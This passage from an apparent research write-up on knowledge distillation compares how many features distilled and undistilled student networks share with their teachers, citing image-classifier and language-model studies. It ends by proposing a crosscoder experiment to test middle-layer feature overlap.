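An undistilled model of the student's size shows how much the student would overlap with the teacher without distillation. Kang and Kim (2026) used this baseline for image classifiers in *What Do Students Learn?*. They trained 20 small networks on labels alone and 20 of the same design with a larger teacher's soft targets, then compared both groups with 20 teachers. The distilled students shared 170 features with the teachers, and the undistilled networks shared 96. The distilled students also used about 60 features per image, close to the teachers' 59, while the undistilled networks used about 71.

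For language models, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in interactions, which are combinations of inputs that jointly affect the output. Distilled students shared more of the teacher's most important interactions than undistilled students did, and discarded others.

So distillation can bring a student's features closer to its teacher's. Kang and Kim showed this for the last layer before the class scores, where matching the teacher's outputs affects the features most directly. They also compared networks that learned the task with and without a teacher, whereas the 1.5B student already had most of its features before on-policy distillation began. A crosscoder trained on a teacher, a student distilled from scratch and an undistilled model of the student's size would show whether distillation also brings features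 closer in the middle layers of a language model.
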